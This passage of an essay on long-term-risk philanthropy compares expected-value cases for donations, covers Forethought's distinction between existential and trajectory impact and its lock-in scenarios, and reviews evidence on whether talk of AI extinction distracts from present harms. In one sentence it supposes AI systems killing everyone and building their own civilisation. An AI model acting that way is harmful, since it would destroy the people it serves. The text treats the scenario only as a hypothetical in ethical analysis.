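Unlike N, however, L is intended to lower the risk of extinction, so the donor starts with a reason to expect that it will, and then has to ask whether something outweighs that reason. She may have no such starting point when she considers N's effect on extinction. If L is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by 10⁻⁹, its expected value is zero. But if the probability of lowering it is 50.5%, L's expected value is 1,000 lives, the same as N's direct benefit. At 60%, it is 20,000 lives. She doesn't have to be very confident that L will help, but she does need some basis for saying 60% instead of 40%.

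Cluelessness also gives a donor no reason to ignore the long future. If she investigates bednets and finds that they raise or lower the risk of extinction, she has learned that people can predictably influence the long future. It would then make sense to look for programmes that influence it more.

### Effects that fade

N might strengthen a government today, and the next government might undo the improvement. In the crisis example, this doesn't matter if the improvement lasts until the crisis, because once intact institutions have helped humanity survive, their later decay doesn't undo that survival. The loss of such improvements is a bigger problem for the claim that N makes the long future better as well as more likely.

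Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates these two kinds of benefit. Using the symbols from earlier, the value of N's effect on the long future is

[P(N) − P(0)] × V(0) + P(N) × [V(N) − V(0)].

The first term, which Forethought calls existential impact, is what the donor gains by making an existential catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is what she gains by improving the future if humanity avoids a catastrophe.

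Existential impact and trajectory impact can have opposite signs. In one of Forethought's examples, terrorists may soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a powerful world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also make every later period 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future without a world government has a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world government would reduce the future's value by 4% overall.

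People who believe that only extinction has permanent effects can dismiss the trajectory term, because they expect dictatorships, wars and changes in values to make no lasting difference. Forethought calls this view persistence scepticism and notes that it also weakens the case for some direct work. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, a civilisation of human origin would still exist, so someone who cares only about whether such a civilisation survives would have no reason to prevent this.

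Forethought rejects persistence scepticism because some values and institutions could be locked in this century, meaning that civilisation would be extremely unlikely ever to leave them behind. It considers lock-in at least as likely as extinction over that period and describes two ways it could happen:

- A government could use artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, AI systems can make exact copies of themselves, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals haven't changed.
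- Groups could divide up other star systems and keep what they first acquired. Distances between stars are so great that defenders might hold a system even against a much stronger attacker.

A temporary change shortly before lock-in could become permanent. Forethought imagines a dictator who at first has secure power for only ten years. He uses that time to secure another twenty, during which he gains control of artificial general intelligence and entrenches his rule indefinitely.

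Suppose there is a 5% chance that lock-in happens while N's effect on institutions lasts, and that eroded institutions would make the locked-in future 20% worse. If N lowers the probability of erosion by one in a million, the improvement is worth

10⁻⁶ × 0.05 × 0.2 × 10¹⁴ = 1,000,000 lives,

ten times as much as L. If the chance of lock-in is 0.5% and the future would be only 2% worse, the improvement is worth 10,000 lives, a tenth as much as L. Forethought's case for lock-in is a judgement about technology that doesn't yet exist, so a donor has little basis for choosing between these figures.

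Even people who expect lock-in may doubt that modest improvements matter. Bostrom has suggested that possible futures may fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, perhaps because any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. In that case, making a catastrophe less likely is almost all anyone can usefully do. Forethought replies that future people might learn what is good and not care, or that groups with different values might divide the universe among themselves. The future's value could then lie almost anywhere between the extremes.

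If Forethought is right, the argument from dependence favours some kinds of near-term work much more than others. Keeping powerful countries democratic, or preventing one company or country from controlling advanced AI, could affect what gets locked in. It is less clear how distributing bednets would. Forethought also suggests requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, so that an early mistake doesn't bind everyone forever.

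### When attention to long-term risk has a cost

Dependence can also run in the other direction. The original calculation includes the 1,000 lives that N would have saved if the donor had not chosen L, but it omits any harm L causes by drawing other people's attention away from present problems.

If the neglect costs 500 lives, L is still worth 99,500 lives. If it also damages institutions enough to raise the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹, that damage cancels L's whole benefit and the 500 deaths remain. Someone who thinks that present harms endanger the long future therefore has a particular reason to worry about distraction.

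People most often make this objection about AI. In 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as the Distraction Argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It allows technology executives to dominate policy debates while they advocate regulating themselves, and AI companies to focus public discussion on future risks. It also leads politicians to focus on possible future developments when they propose laws.
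2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were already powerful, and companies in industries such as tobacco have usually tried to play down the risks of their products.

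They find little evidence that companies mainly talk about the future. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. Among politicians, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses.

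They also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, since worry about one danger can make people take others more seriously. They accept there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone concerned with present harms might prioritise removing biased material from training data, which might do little to prevent extinction. Overall, they judge the Distraction Argument largely unsupported.

The paper's examples make the strongest versions of the argument look implausible but can't rule out a moderate effect. For example, California might have passed stronger laws on present harms if legislators had spent less time on catastrophic ones. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so critics may want an independent assessment.

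### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three preregistered online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi based the items on real news and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact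 would be.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. A small P value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 (scale 1–5) | Study 2 (scale 1–10) | Study 3 (scale 1–5) | Study 3 (scale 1–10) |
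|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | – | +0.36 (0.37) | – | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | – | −0.42 (0.051) | – | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks without consistently making them less worried about immediate ones. In the second study, worry about immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the estimate was slightly positive, and participants in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

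This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a government that spends more on one problem has less for others. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about petitions and policies, but they tested the distraction hypothesis using only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that their result counts against distraction among individuals, but notes that it doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented present harms less visible.

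Swoboda and colleagues cite some evidence about institutions from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew. But growth alone doesn't rule out distraction. If funding for work on present harms rose from $100 million to $120 million, but would have risen to $150 million without the attention to extinction, that work would have lost $30 million. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to compare similar funders or governments that gave existential risk different amounts of attention.

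Attention to present harms might even help people who want to prevent extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't led to lasting public pressure for AI regulation, and that people become more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and concern in a survey is not the same as sustained pressure. Even if the messages create such pressure, voters worried about jobs may demand laws that protect jobs and do nothing about extinction.
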